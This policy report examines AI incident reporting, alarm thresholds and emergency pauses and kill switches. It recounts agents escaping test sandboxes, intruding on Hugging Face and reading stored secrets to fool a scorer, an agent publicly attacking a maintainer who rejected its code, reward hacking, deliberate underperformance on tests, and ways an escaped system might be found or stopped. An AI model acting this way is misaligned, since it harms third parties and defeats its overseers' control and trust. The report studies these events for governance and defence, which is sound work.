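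A report filed within hours can often establish little more than that an incident happened. According to KQED, OpenAI's first public account said its models had broken into Hugging Face because they thought it might hold the answers to their test. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that investigators concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked. Early reports will often be wrong in this way, so the rules need to make corrections easy. The two state laws allow amended reports, and the EU Code requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make a company's lawyers less inclined to delay reporting.

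The main burdens of reporting are keeping staff on call and spending time on false alarms. The most sensitive content in a report is likely to be a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. The flaw in OpenAI's package server was previously unknown, and a detailed report could have taught others to exploit it. But a competitor could have checked its own servers if told only that agents were getting out through internal package servers.

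A standing feed could reveal a problem before it becomes an incident, or show that two developers' models have developed the same weakness in the same month. The closest rule in force is California's, which requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York, the regulator will have to agree to any alternative schedule. Three months is slow, given that the OpenAI episode lasted about two months, from the first message board to the last shutdown, and could have fallen entirely between two summaries.

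A faster feed would need tests standardised across developers and expert staff to run them continuously. It could also give false comfort, because researchers have shown that some models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. It would put bigger commercial secrets at risk than an incident report does. Regular results on unreleased models would show competitors or foreign governments how far ahead a developer is and perhaps when it will release its next product. They could also show thieves which model's weights are worth stealing.

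Automatic signals might include a data centre's power use, chip activity and outgoing network traffic, which could show that a very large computation is running or that a supposedly isolated machine is contacting the internet. Zhang and colleagues suggest that compute providers watch their clusters for signs of an AI system copying itself. These signals do not depend on a developer's willingness to report, but someone still has to interpret them, and OpenAI misread both a security alert and a server crash.

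The cost would include equipment at each site, protection against tampering, and analysts to distinguish an escape from ordinary work. Raw signals would expose the size and timing of training runs and, in a rented data centre, the activity of unrelated customers. Governments would also be reluctant to show a rival where their compute is and how heavily they use it. Keeping the raw data in the country and passing on only the alarms would protect most of this information, but the foreign recipient would have to trust the sender's filtering.

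The report due within hours seems the best place to start for emergency pauses. It reveals the least information, and it could have helped in July if OpenAI had sent it at the first sign of an escape.

### A two-layer early-warning proposal

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposes combining incident reports with regular measurements. The proposal is based on bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when supervisors began to watch for risks building up across many banks at once as well as inside each one. It includes models that developers use internally, which most existing rules cover poorly.

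The reporting layer begins with "finders", who can be a developer's own test teams, outside testers it has hired, independent researchers or government evaluators. They report dangerous abilities, signs of autonomy or loss of control, security breaches such as stolen weights, and alignment failures such as hidden backdoors, even if no harm has occurred. An agent avoiding oversight would qualify, so the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May probably would have too. Each report describes the evidence, where the model is in use, how secure it is and its latest scores on the measurements in the second layer.

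A government coordinator receives the reports and ranks them by how far the damage could spread, whether a compromise is confirmed, and whether other developers show the same pattern. In the United States, Mehta suggests the Bureau of Industry and Security for legal intake and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, for technical work. The coordinator sends each report to one of four working groups, which cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft and sabotage. The groups have plans ready to isolate networks, revoke access and escalate the worst cases to the National Security Council. Developers' staff can serve in the groups but must step aside from reports about their own company.

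The coordinator can compare incidents across developers. If the same method of defeating safeguards works on models at two companies within a set period, the coordinator can raise an alarm that neither company could have raised alone.

The second layer scores each model in three ways. The first score, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

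C is the compute used in training. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the frontier. Suppose a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations has an autonomy of 0.8. Its score is 1.6 × 10²⁵ in a sandbox, where its reach is 0.05, and ten times as high with a reach of 0.5.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 100 hours from a fully independent tester count as 100 if the tester can examine the model's internals, but as 20 if the tester can only send it prompts. The Alignment Robustness Score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Models that could cause great damage, have had little testing or behave inconsistently face tighter controls, such as stronger isolation,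 fewer tools, slower deployment and independent audits.

The July incident shows a weakness in the first score. OpenAI's agents were supposed to have almost no reach, so their ECAR would have been low until somebody noticed that they had got out. Mehta proposes a minimum value for the reach of very capable models, which would have helped a little. Mehta also proposes a new score whenever a model's reach changes, but this would have come too late because OpenAI did not know that the reach had changed.

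National coordinators would pass alerts across borders. The EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute would play the same role as the American agencies, and the coordinators would share a report format and agree to recognise one another's work. The model is the Basel Committee, which sets banking standards that each country's own supervisor carries out. The proposal sets no deadline for passing on an alert and leaves harmonising the national coordinators to future work. Mehta thinks basic alignment among the United States, the EU and a third major jurisdiction would do much to deter developers from moving to countries with weaker rules. For frontier work, the third jurisdiction would make little difference unless it were China.

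Mehta begins with a voluntary pilot partly because neither American agency has the authority to demand incident reports, and CAISI has focused on standards and innovation since 2025. A pilot would not depend on a single executive order that the next president could revoke. It could also test the measurements in exercises, such as a simulated theft by an insider, and give legislators a working specification to build on. Testing matters because the scores are still uncalibrated estimates, and Mehta acknowledges the objection that they could create false confidence.

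A voluntary pilot will mostly attract developers that are already willing to disclose, and the proposal does not cover deliberate non-compliance. The pilot could therefore show whether the format works and how quickly a coordinator can respond, but not how many incidents go unreported. Developers may also fear that a government could later use the reports for surveillance or coercion. Mehta's safeguards include legal limits on how officials may use the reports, a ban on collecting weights or user data, and an end date for the system unless legislators renew it. These safeguards would have to be in place before the first report, because a developer cannot take back what it has already told the government.

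## What evidence should set off an alarm or a pause?

A regulator that receives a report still has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to justify warning other countries or stopping work. If the threshold is too high, the warning comes after the damage, but if it is too low, developers have to stop unnecessarily so often that they begin to ignore the alarms.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but they have not published criteria for when to use it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for which incidents to report, so either could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

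### Harm, behaviour and test results

An alarm or a pause can be based on harm that has already happened, on dangerous behaviour or a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone, or on a test result showing that a model could do something dangerous.

Harm is the easiest of these to agree on. In July a harm trigger could have set off an alarm once Hugging Face found an intruder on its servers. By then OpenAI's agents had been escaping their sandboxes for weeks, but a harm trigger cannot go off until somebody is harmed. It is especially poor at catching the theft of model weights, because a thief may do nothing visible with them for months, and the developer may never learn that a later attack used its model.

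A behaviour trigger can work earlier. The OpenAI model that got into Australia's Medicare system in June entered non-public parts of a statistics service. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. By that account there was little harm to report, but the unauthorised entry would itself be a behaviour trigger. Such a trigger depends on somebody noticing and understanding the behaviour, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in May and June. It also misses a model that has a dangerous ability but has not yet used it.

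A test can reveal such an ability before release. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that a developer should pause whenever one of its models fails a set of dangerous-capability tests, and other developers should then pause work on similar models. A test might show, for example, that a model makes it much easier for an untrained person to obtain a harmful pathogen. But testers find only the abilities they look for, and some models can deliberately underperform. A test of ability also doesn't show what a model will do with it. When OpenAI was measuring hacking skill in July, no score would have revealed that the agents had left the test.

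Alaga and Schuett do not say how bad a result has to be to trigger a pause. They want a very high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but they also want it to catch every model that could do severe harm, and they call how to balance these aims an open question. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause on finding "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, a term nobody has defined.

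### A trial on ten incidents

The most detailed attempt to write such definitions comes from Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They drew up a series of questions for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, then applied it to ten real cases. The questions cover eight criteria, in this order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
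2. Is the AI system in scope? The framework itself excludes no field, not even military use.
3. Does the incident call for immediate escalation? It does if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has taken the weights of a model that could greatly help wrongdoers and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained, or if the developer cannot confirm that it can correct or shut down its system.
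4. Does the incident share a cause with recent ones? If so, assessors add the harms together. They look back about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 days for a similar use or group of users, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models.
5. Has the harm reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a standard scale?
6. Is the incident spreading in a way that takes international coordination to contain?
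7. Has it done irreversible harm with consequences in other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that could have reached level 4 or 5, through a failure that other developers' systems might share?

A yes to question 3, 5, 6 or 7 means "escalate", which calls for an international response. A yes to question 8 alone means "alert", which means sending information or offering help. Anything else is a "discard" and needs no international action, though a national authority may still investigate. None of these outcomes is itself a pause, but in a linked system governments would begin to consider one at "escalate".

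| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm to critical infrastructure |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexual images of real people, including children | Escalate | Many small harms, spread over at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed its database | Alert | Near miss; researchers found the hole first |
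| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Cross-border pattern, with deaths |
| An agent publicly attacked a programmer | Alert | Could be severe if many agents did it |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israeli military used AI to select targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| School shooting in British Columbia | Discard | AI might have given warning but was not a cause |
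| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI | Escalate | Severe harm when assessors combined linked incidents |
| A Russian network planted disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalate | Severe, lasting and cross-border harm |

Five incidents were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. Two of the lower outcomes look surprising at first.

The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had submitted code to matplotlib, a software library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent researched the maintainer and published a blog post accusing them of bias. Gomez and colleagues class this as strategic misalignment, meaning the agent pursued a goal against the people overseeing its work. The assessors gave the incident only an alert because they judged that the developer could still intervene, found no earlier pattern, and counted damage to one person's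 reputation as minor. It qualified under the near-miss question because the same retaliation by many agents could do severe harm.

That judgement is open to doubt. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on, so it is hard to see how anyone could have confirmed that the developer was able to shut it down. On a strict reading of question 3, the case should have gone straight to "escalate".

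The ricin case failed at question 1. Indian police arrested a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence showed that he had used AI. The framework immediately escalated a variant in which a model had helped make the poison. But under the instructions for question 1, assessors should keep a case open when the evidence is incomplete, and the accused's chat history, if there was any, would be with the police and OpenAI. Gomez and colleagues ask whether the framework needs a "hold for investigation" outcome, and it probably does for suspected chemical or biological attacks.

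Gomez and colleagues discarded the military case under an exclusion that, according to the framework, does not exist. They also give two different explanations for why the Grok case escalated, one based on the severity of the combined harm and the other on its spread across borders. These inconsistencies suggest that other assessors could easily reach different results, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge.

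The sample is also small, with only ten cases, and the last two overlap because the planted disinformation was part of the wider Russian campaign. The authors chose and graded the cases themselves and had no independent set of right answers, so the split of five, two and three doesn't measure accuracy. More importantly for an emergency pause, question 3 did not decide any of the ten real cases, and the immediate triggers fired only in invented variants. The trial is better evidence about where written rules become hard to apply than about whether these rules would catch an emergency.

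### Four faults in existing rules

Gomez and colleagues also compared their criteria with the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, and found four faults.

#### Waiting for confirmed harm

Developers usually see the danger first, but they have little incentive to report it and often cannot see the harm that follows. A rule that requires confirmed harm therefore depends on information that the reporting company may never have.

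The legal texts mostly support this criticism. Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidance, defines a serious incident by four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

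Only the breach of rights can count without a further finding of harm.

However, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice goes further than the Act. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists the theft of model weights among the serious cybersecurity breaches that signatories must report. Gomez and colleagues are right about the Act's definition, but a developer that has signed the Code must report stolen weights even if the theft has not yet hurt anyone.

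In California, the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about
- loss of control that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

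A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

As Gomez and colleagues say, only the deception clause applies before any harm occurs. It does not cover deception during a test designed to elicit it. The agents in July were trying to fool an automatic scorer in a hacking test, so lawyers could argue about whether the clause covered this.

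Gomez and colleagues make one mistake about SB 53. They say a theft of weights counts if it leads to property damage, but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower chapter. The narrower definition that governs developers' reports requires death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report a theft that caused only financial loss.

The harm requirement was deliberate. An analysis from the California Legislature lists an amendment that narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The narrower categories would mean fewer reports and less work for the state, but they also exclude the earliest warnings.

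California's list of incidents does not include dangerous test results. Large developers must set and publish their own capability thresholds, but crossing one is not an incident under the law.

#### Treating each incident separately

At the peak of the Grok case, users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. An assessor looking at one image at a time would never have reached the severe level. EU rules already require financial firms to combine related computer failures over a rolling six months. SB 53 has no such provision, and its definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident".

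A rule for combining incidents could have linked the test escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta if one office had received reports of all three. It would still miss incidents that produce no signal in any developer's own systems, such as the Russian campaign, which intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered.

#### Thresholds that nobody can test in a hurry

To use the AI Act's clause on fundamental rights, a developer would need to list the relevant obligations, decide what would breach each one, and identify signs of a breach that it could find in its own data. Gomez and colleagues also object to the phrase "serious harm to a person's health".

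The Commission's draft guidance answers part of that objection. The guidance covers life-threatening illness, impairment of the body, and conditions that require or prolong a hospital stay, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). But Freshfields, another law firm, points out that it concerns "high-risk" AI systems and does not address the separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers also cannot see hospital admissions, however well the guidance defines them. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on signs that developers can measure, and testing those signs in exercises.

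#### Treating lasting conditions as single events

OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The problem has no clear start or end, so an alarm triggered by its existence would never stop. But if it isn't counted as a trigger at all, nobody will notice when it gets worse.

Gomez and colleagues propose measuring such harms continuously and raising an alarm when they rise abnormally, as financial regulators do with fraud losses. This fault matters least for an emergency pause, because stopping work for a few days does little about a problem that lasts for years. A sudden jump in these harms after a model update might justify withdrawing the update, though.

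### How often would an alarm be right?

Earlier triggers catch more emergencies but also produce more false alarms. As an invented example, suppose a check catches 95% of real emergencies and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of harmless cases, and that one case in 10,000 is a real emergency. Nobody knows the true rate for AI.

Out of a million cases, 100 are real emergencies, and the check catches 95 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms among the 999,900 harmless cases. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct. Most alarms are false even though the check is accurate, because harmless cases are so much more common than real emergencies.

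A second check that is equally good and fully independent makes alarms much more reliable. If an alarm counts only when both checks agree, about 90 real emergencies and 100 false alarms remain, so about 47% of alarms are correct. But requiring agreement also raises the number of missed emergencies from five in 100 to about ten.

| Method | Real emergencies caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
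|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two independent checks | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two checks that share half of the first one's false alarms | 90 | 5,050 | 1.8% |

The last row shows what happens when the checks are not independent. If a developer sends two regulators the same report and it contains a misread log, both will probably make the same mistake. The row assumes that half of the first check's false alarms come from errors in the shared report and that the second check always repeats them, which removes nearly all the benefit of a second check. Even if only a tenth of the false alarms came from shared errors, fewer than 8% of alarms would be correct. Reviews by ten governments could still add little to a single check if all ten relied on the same report.

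Independent checks need separate evidence. When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings on 20 July, each had evidence from its own servers, and the two sets matched. That agreement was far more convincing than a second reading of OpenAI's logs would have been.

Checking only the more suspicious cases also helps. If one in 100 of the cases checked were real, about 49% of the alarms from a single check of the same quality would be correct.

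### Matching the response to the evidence

A developer that reviewed 10,000 cases a year with the single check would get about 100 false alarms and roughly one real one. If every alarm stopped work at all developers, they would stop about twice a week. With two independent checks, they would stop about twice a year, and roughly one of them would be for a real emergency.

The single check is still useful if it triggers a response less disruptive than a pause. Suppose a response costs C and prevents a loss of L when the emergency is real. If p is the probability that the alarm is right, the response is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C. At 0.9%, the loss has to be more than about 106 times the cost, while at 47% it has to be a little over twice the cost. Asking an engineer to examine one test easily meets this condition at 0.9%, but stopping every frontier developer for a week might not.

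This is the case for a graduated response, in which a weak signal leads to notification and inspection and a strong one leads to a pause. Some Chinese proposals work this way. Zhang and colleagues describe a voluntary framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, that sets "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous abilities. A model that approaches a yellow line gets more protection and oversight. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on its further development or release. In biology, a model would cross one red line by making harmful agents easier to acquire and spread.

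OpenAI's alarm of 27 June would have been a weak signal on this scale and would not have justified stopping work at other companies. But notification and inspection would have made someone find out where the agents' traffic was going, which was probably all the situation required at that stage.

The objection to waiting for certainty is that it may leave no time to act. Someone could copy a model's weights before an inspector opens the logs. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of stored secrets in the few hours between the alarm and the first shutdowns.

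A graduated response does not require certainty, because the calculation above supports pausing for an alarm that is probably false if the possible loss is large enough. Gomez and colleagues apply similar reasoning to irreversible harm and tell assessors to start from the worst case that the first report allows. They draw on the economists Arrow and Fisher, who showed in 1974 that when consequences are uncertain, avoiding an irreversible step has a value of its own because it leaves people free to act on what they learn later. Pausing a training run preserves that freedom because the developer can restart it, whereas nobody can reliably recall model weights once they are stolen.

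Regulators can also save time by agreeing on a short list of events to escalate immediately, without debating their severity, much as international health rules require countries to report certain diseases every time. Gomez and colleagues would reserve such a list for cases where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its effects. These three conditions are a reasonable first draft.

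A list can establish how serious an event is, but someone still has to confirm that it happened. For the fastest dangers, the developer could stop the affected system at once, for a fixed number of hours, while others look for separate evidence. The stop would lapse if they found none. Most of these stops would prove unnecessary, so they would have to be narrow enough for developers to tolerate dozens a year. Other companies could wait for the separate evidence before pausing, unless the first finding suggested that their systems were also in immediate danger.

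## How can a running model or a training run be stopped?

Once somebody decides on a pause, a person or program that controls the right account or machine has to carry it out. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out the options. It starts from the emergency systems at refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous. A refinery has one operator and a fixed location, while a model may run in many buildings under several companies' control, so the paper describes switches at several levels. Each switch has an "intervention owner", meaning whoever has the technical ability to use it, and this may not be the developer.

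### From one account to the power supply

The speeds below are estimates, and they assume that the controller already knows what to switch off.

| Where the stop acts | Who controls it | Likely speed | What else it interrupts | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user account or single capability | The model's provider | Seconds if automatic | That customer's other work | Misuse by one customer |
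| The model service | The developer, or a cloud company selling access | Minutes to hours | Every customer of the model | A fault in a released model |
| The developer's cluster | The developer | Minutes for a known job, days to find every copy | Other research on the same machines | A dangerous training run or internal test |
| The cloud provider | The cloud company | Minutes to hours | Everything the customer runs there | A customer that can't or won't stop |
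| Network links | Data-centre operators and network companies | Minutes | All other traffic on the link | An agent attacking outside systems |
| Chips | The data-centre operator | Minutes | Other work on those chips | A run that software controls fail to stop |
| Electrical power | The data-centre operator or the electricity company | Minutes to hours | Every user of the building, or of the local grid | A last resort |

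This order is only roughly from narrow to broad because, as Feldgoise and colleagues point out, an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and block one internet address or many.

The narrowest stops are often automatic. In its hacking tests, Anthropic now uses a classifier, a program that looks for attempts to escape the test. The classifier blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar monitor for customers' use of Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities. If the monitor halts a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that reaches the model through another company's software stops without that option. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and some with no obvious connection to hacking.

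A provider can also close a criminal's account or block their IP address. None of this helps if the provider doesn't know that anything is wrong, or if the dangerous system is an internal prototype with no customers.

A cloud company can cut off a developer's access to computing without the developer's help, so it is the obvious fallback when a developer refuses to act. But the company may know only how many chips a customer is using, not what they are computing. In that case it would have to stop the customer's harmless work, such as a medical project, along with the dangerous run.

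Cutting network links affects agents and training runs differently. An agent usually consists of a model that decides what to do next and a separate program that carries out the decisions, often on another computer. If an operator cuts the connection between them, the program gets no further instructions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) based its August 2026 advice partly on this. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the agency wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately. It warns that stopping the agent's process may not be enough, and that organisations may also need to restrict its network access and its communication with the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the agency advises running the agent's program, its supporting systems and the model separately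 where possible, which would make the connection between the program and the model easier to cut. The advice is interim while the NCSC prepares formal guidance.

A training run can continue without a network connection to anything outside the data centre, but it depends on the links inside because its chips constantly exchange results. An operator could stop the run by cutting those links, halting the job in software or switching off the chips.

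Cutting a data centre's electricity is the least selective way to stop a model or training run, because it also stops the work of every other customer in the building. If the electricity company cuts off a whole district, homes and hospitals lose power too. Cutting the electricity is also not always the fastest method, since data centres have backup supplies.

Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to find out where the incident comes from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. In July, OpenAI controlled nearly every intervention it needed, and finding out where the attack came from took most of the time.

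### Why a stop gets weaker as the model spreads

A training run in one data centre is the easiest to stop because one developer controls it, the chips are in a known place and no customer depends on it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so stopping loses only the work since the last save. They can also undo part of a run. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs of reward hacking, in which a model collects its training rewards without doing the task properly. The company resumed from a copy saved before the model had learned the behaviour and changed the tasks to prevent a repeat.

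A model that serves customers from many data centres is harder to stop. The developer can refuse new requests, but it also has to find test versions, copies that its own staff are using, and copies that cloud companies run. Even on its own systems, OpenAI found a version of its research prototype four days after it had ended all other use of the model.

Stopping every copy of a model gets much harder as more operators run it. If each operator independently has a 95% chance of stopping all the copies it holds, the chance that every copy is stopped is about 60% with ten operators (0.95¹⁰) and about 8% with 50. A leftover copy that only answers questions may do little harm while engineers look for it, but one that can copy itself to new machines could undo the whole stop.

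An agent's actions may continue to affect other people's systems after the agent has stopped. Stopping it may not cancel a payment it has already ordered, as an opinion article in Gulf News points out, and will not restore records it has changed. It may also have left an ordinary program running on somebody else's server, and that program can keep running without the model.

The developer usually has no right to enter those systems and clean up, so it needs help from their owners, who may not know they have a problem. When Anthropic investigated break-ins by its own models, neither of the two affected organisations it reached had detected the activity. The NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' traffic easy for outsiders to trace, for example by using internet addresses that lead back to a named owner. This wouldn't help against an agent that hides its identity, but it would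 have helped Hugging Face, which could see its intruder in July without knowing whom to call.

If a model's weights have been stolen or openly released, there may be nobody to contact to shut it down. Control over data centres limits large-scale use, but copies on private machines mostly cannot be stopped.

A single person may be able to stop a training run if they know which job to end. Once a model's weights are published, stopping it would require thousands of people to shut down their own copies, including many who don't want to and some whom nobody can identify.

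### What exists and what is missing

Three researchers at MIRI, a nonprofit that argues for a long-term halt, have described 35 technical measures that a government would need to enforce one (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates 15 of the measures high for readiness, meaning that no technological hurdle remains. It rates 12 medium, meaning that real-world use would take significant effort, and eight low, meaning that they lack even a working prototype.

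| Readiness in July 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|
| High | Tracking chip shipments; inspecting data centres; monitoring or restricting work at the data-centre level; limiting the open release of models |
| Medium | Gathering AI chips into a few registered data centres; protecting weights from theft; deciding which data centres to monitor |
| Low | Chips that report their own location; chips that enforce rules on their use; software that monitors or restricts computing; models that run only on particular hardware |

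A measure can have a high grade even if no government has put it in place. For example, today's technology is enough for inspectors to visit a data centre, but they would also need legal authority, training and a list of addresses.

Barnett and colleagues also ask whether each measure restricts training, inference (running a finished model) or post-training (further training that improves a model after its main run). In an emergency, limits on training come too late if the dangerous model already exists. Someone would then have to restrict inference, and perhaps also post-training to prevent users from making the model more capable.

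*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* compares five plans for restricting dangerous AI. One would stop the production of advanced AI chips worldwide. Barnett and colleagues like this plan because the factories are few, large and fragile, and rival countries could easily check that they had closed. It would be almost useless in an emergency, since the chips already in data centres would keep running. Another plan, Last-minute Wake-up, begins with an emergency shutdown and then sets up worldwide monitoring of compute. All five plans require substantial control over compute, and most rely on at least some measures with a low grade. MIRI's web page for the paper describes the ideas as preliminary, so the grades are best read as informed first estimates.

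An emergency pause needs much less than these plans do. If the dangerous work is in a known data centre and the operator cooperates, the necessary controls already exist. The missing technology matters mainly when the operator does not cooperate or nobody knows where the model is running.

#### Chips that need a licence to keep running

One proposed solution for uncooperative operators is a chip that works only while it holds a valid licence. The regulator would use a secret digital key to sign each licence, which would allow a particular chip to run for a set time. The chip would check the signature, count down the time and then stop or slow sharply unless a new licence arrived. To order a pause, the regulator would stop renewing licences.

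Such chips have not been built yet. They would be among the hardware-enabled mechanisms that Barnett and colleagues grade as low, and chips already in data centres would presumably lack the feature.

The speed of a pause would depend on how long each licence lasted. If licences lasted seven days and expired at evenly spread times, half the chips would still be running after three and a half days. That might be fast enough for a long pause, but the July attack on Hugging Face lasted only three days. One-hour licences would be fast enough, but every chip would need almost constant contact with the regulator, and a fault in the regulator's computers could stop everyone's models, including those used by hospitals. A thief with the signing key could keep chips running through a pause, and whoever controlled the licensing office could shut down much of the industry. Governments would probably not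 accept chips that a rival could switch off.

#### When the model has already escaped

In an appendix, Barnett and colleagues propose four kinds of measures for emergencies, including when an AI system has begun running outside its operators' control.

Authorities would first try to find the hardware running the system, for example through the system's internet address. In the best case, the system would have reached only a few data centres. In the worst case, there would be many copies on personal computers or a network of hijacked machines. Barnett and colleagues accept that finding all of these copies might be effectively impossible.

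Authorities could also make it harder for an escaped system to spread. Cloud companies, banks and online job platforms could check that their customers are real people, and engineers could look in advance for the security flaws such a system would exploit. Much of this is ordinary security work and would be useful even if no AI system ever escaped.

Switching off a system confined to data centres would be fairly straightforward. For one that had spread to ordinary computers, Barnett and colleagues suggest research into shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulse weapons, and using cyberweapons. They don't claim that any of these would work. Many of these measures would do more damage than most of the incidents in which a government might consider them, so there is a stronger case for preventing an escape than for relying on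 a last-minute shutdown.

The remaining proposal is to put circuit breakers on stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that a failure caused by AI does not cascade. The breakers protect the systems around the model and work even when nobody can find the model.

### The company pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work in July and August 2026. OpenAI's account is *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), and Anthropic's is *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). Much of the stopped work was reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

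| What stopped | For how long | Grounds for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: frontier models running in research clusters with code execution or internet tools | Varied by workload | Individual review, and changes where necessary |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
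| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Until some point before 31 August | New rules for outside testers |
| Anthropic: its own hacking tests | "Briefly" | Real-time blocking, stronger isolation and a search of recent test records |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | A new classifier; manual review for some tasks |

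OpenAI wrote that it imposed the first of these stops immediately after the Hugging Face incident. But the company admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Fortune, 2026). The largest training run restarted 39 days after OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings.

The UK AI Security Institute acted much faster when an OpenAI model it was testing put attack code on a server on the public internet, outside the boundaries of the test. According to OpenAI, the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. This was about the easiest kind of case, because the institute was stopping a test that it ran itself.

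OpenAI's new procedure would take about as long. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, then allows another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI's agents would read about 170 stored secrets in an hour at their average rate on 19 July. The procedure would have reduced the damage without preventing it, which is a reason to let software block the most dangerous actions before a person reviews them. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

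Neither company stopped everything. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers. Anthropic halted only the reinforcement learning tasks that it considered higher-risk. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of those models' training for several weeks. The statements are compatible because the first concerns whole models and the second concerns particular tasks, but they show that "pause" can mean different things. A rule requiring every developer to "pause training" would need to specify which jobs had to stop.

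On 7 August OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because of what the model might be able to do, although Astra had played no part in the July attack, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI then required its strictest security for all Astra work, and on 18 August many jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. It moved safety research first, which seems sensible because a pause will last longer if it also stops the people investigating the danger.

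Both companies set their own conditions for resuming and decided for themselves when they had met them. Anthropic restarted most of its reinforcement learning before it had finished working out why its models had misbehaved. It had not established, for example, whether the models realised they were on the real internet. OpenAI restarted its largest run once its new requirements were in place but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. So both developers resumed work when they believed they could contain a repeat, without waiting for a full explanation. This is some evidence that an emergency pause can end within weeks, but it doesn't show that the conditions for resuming were strict enough.

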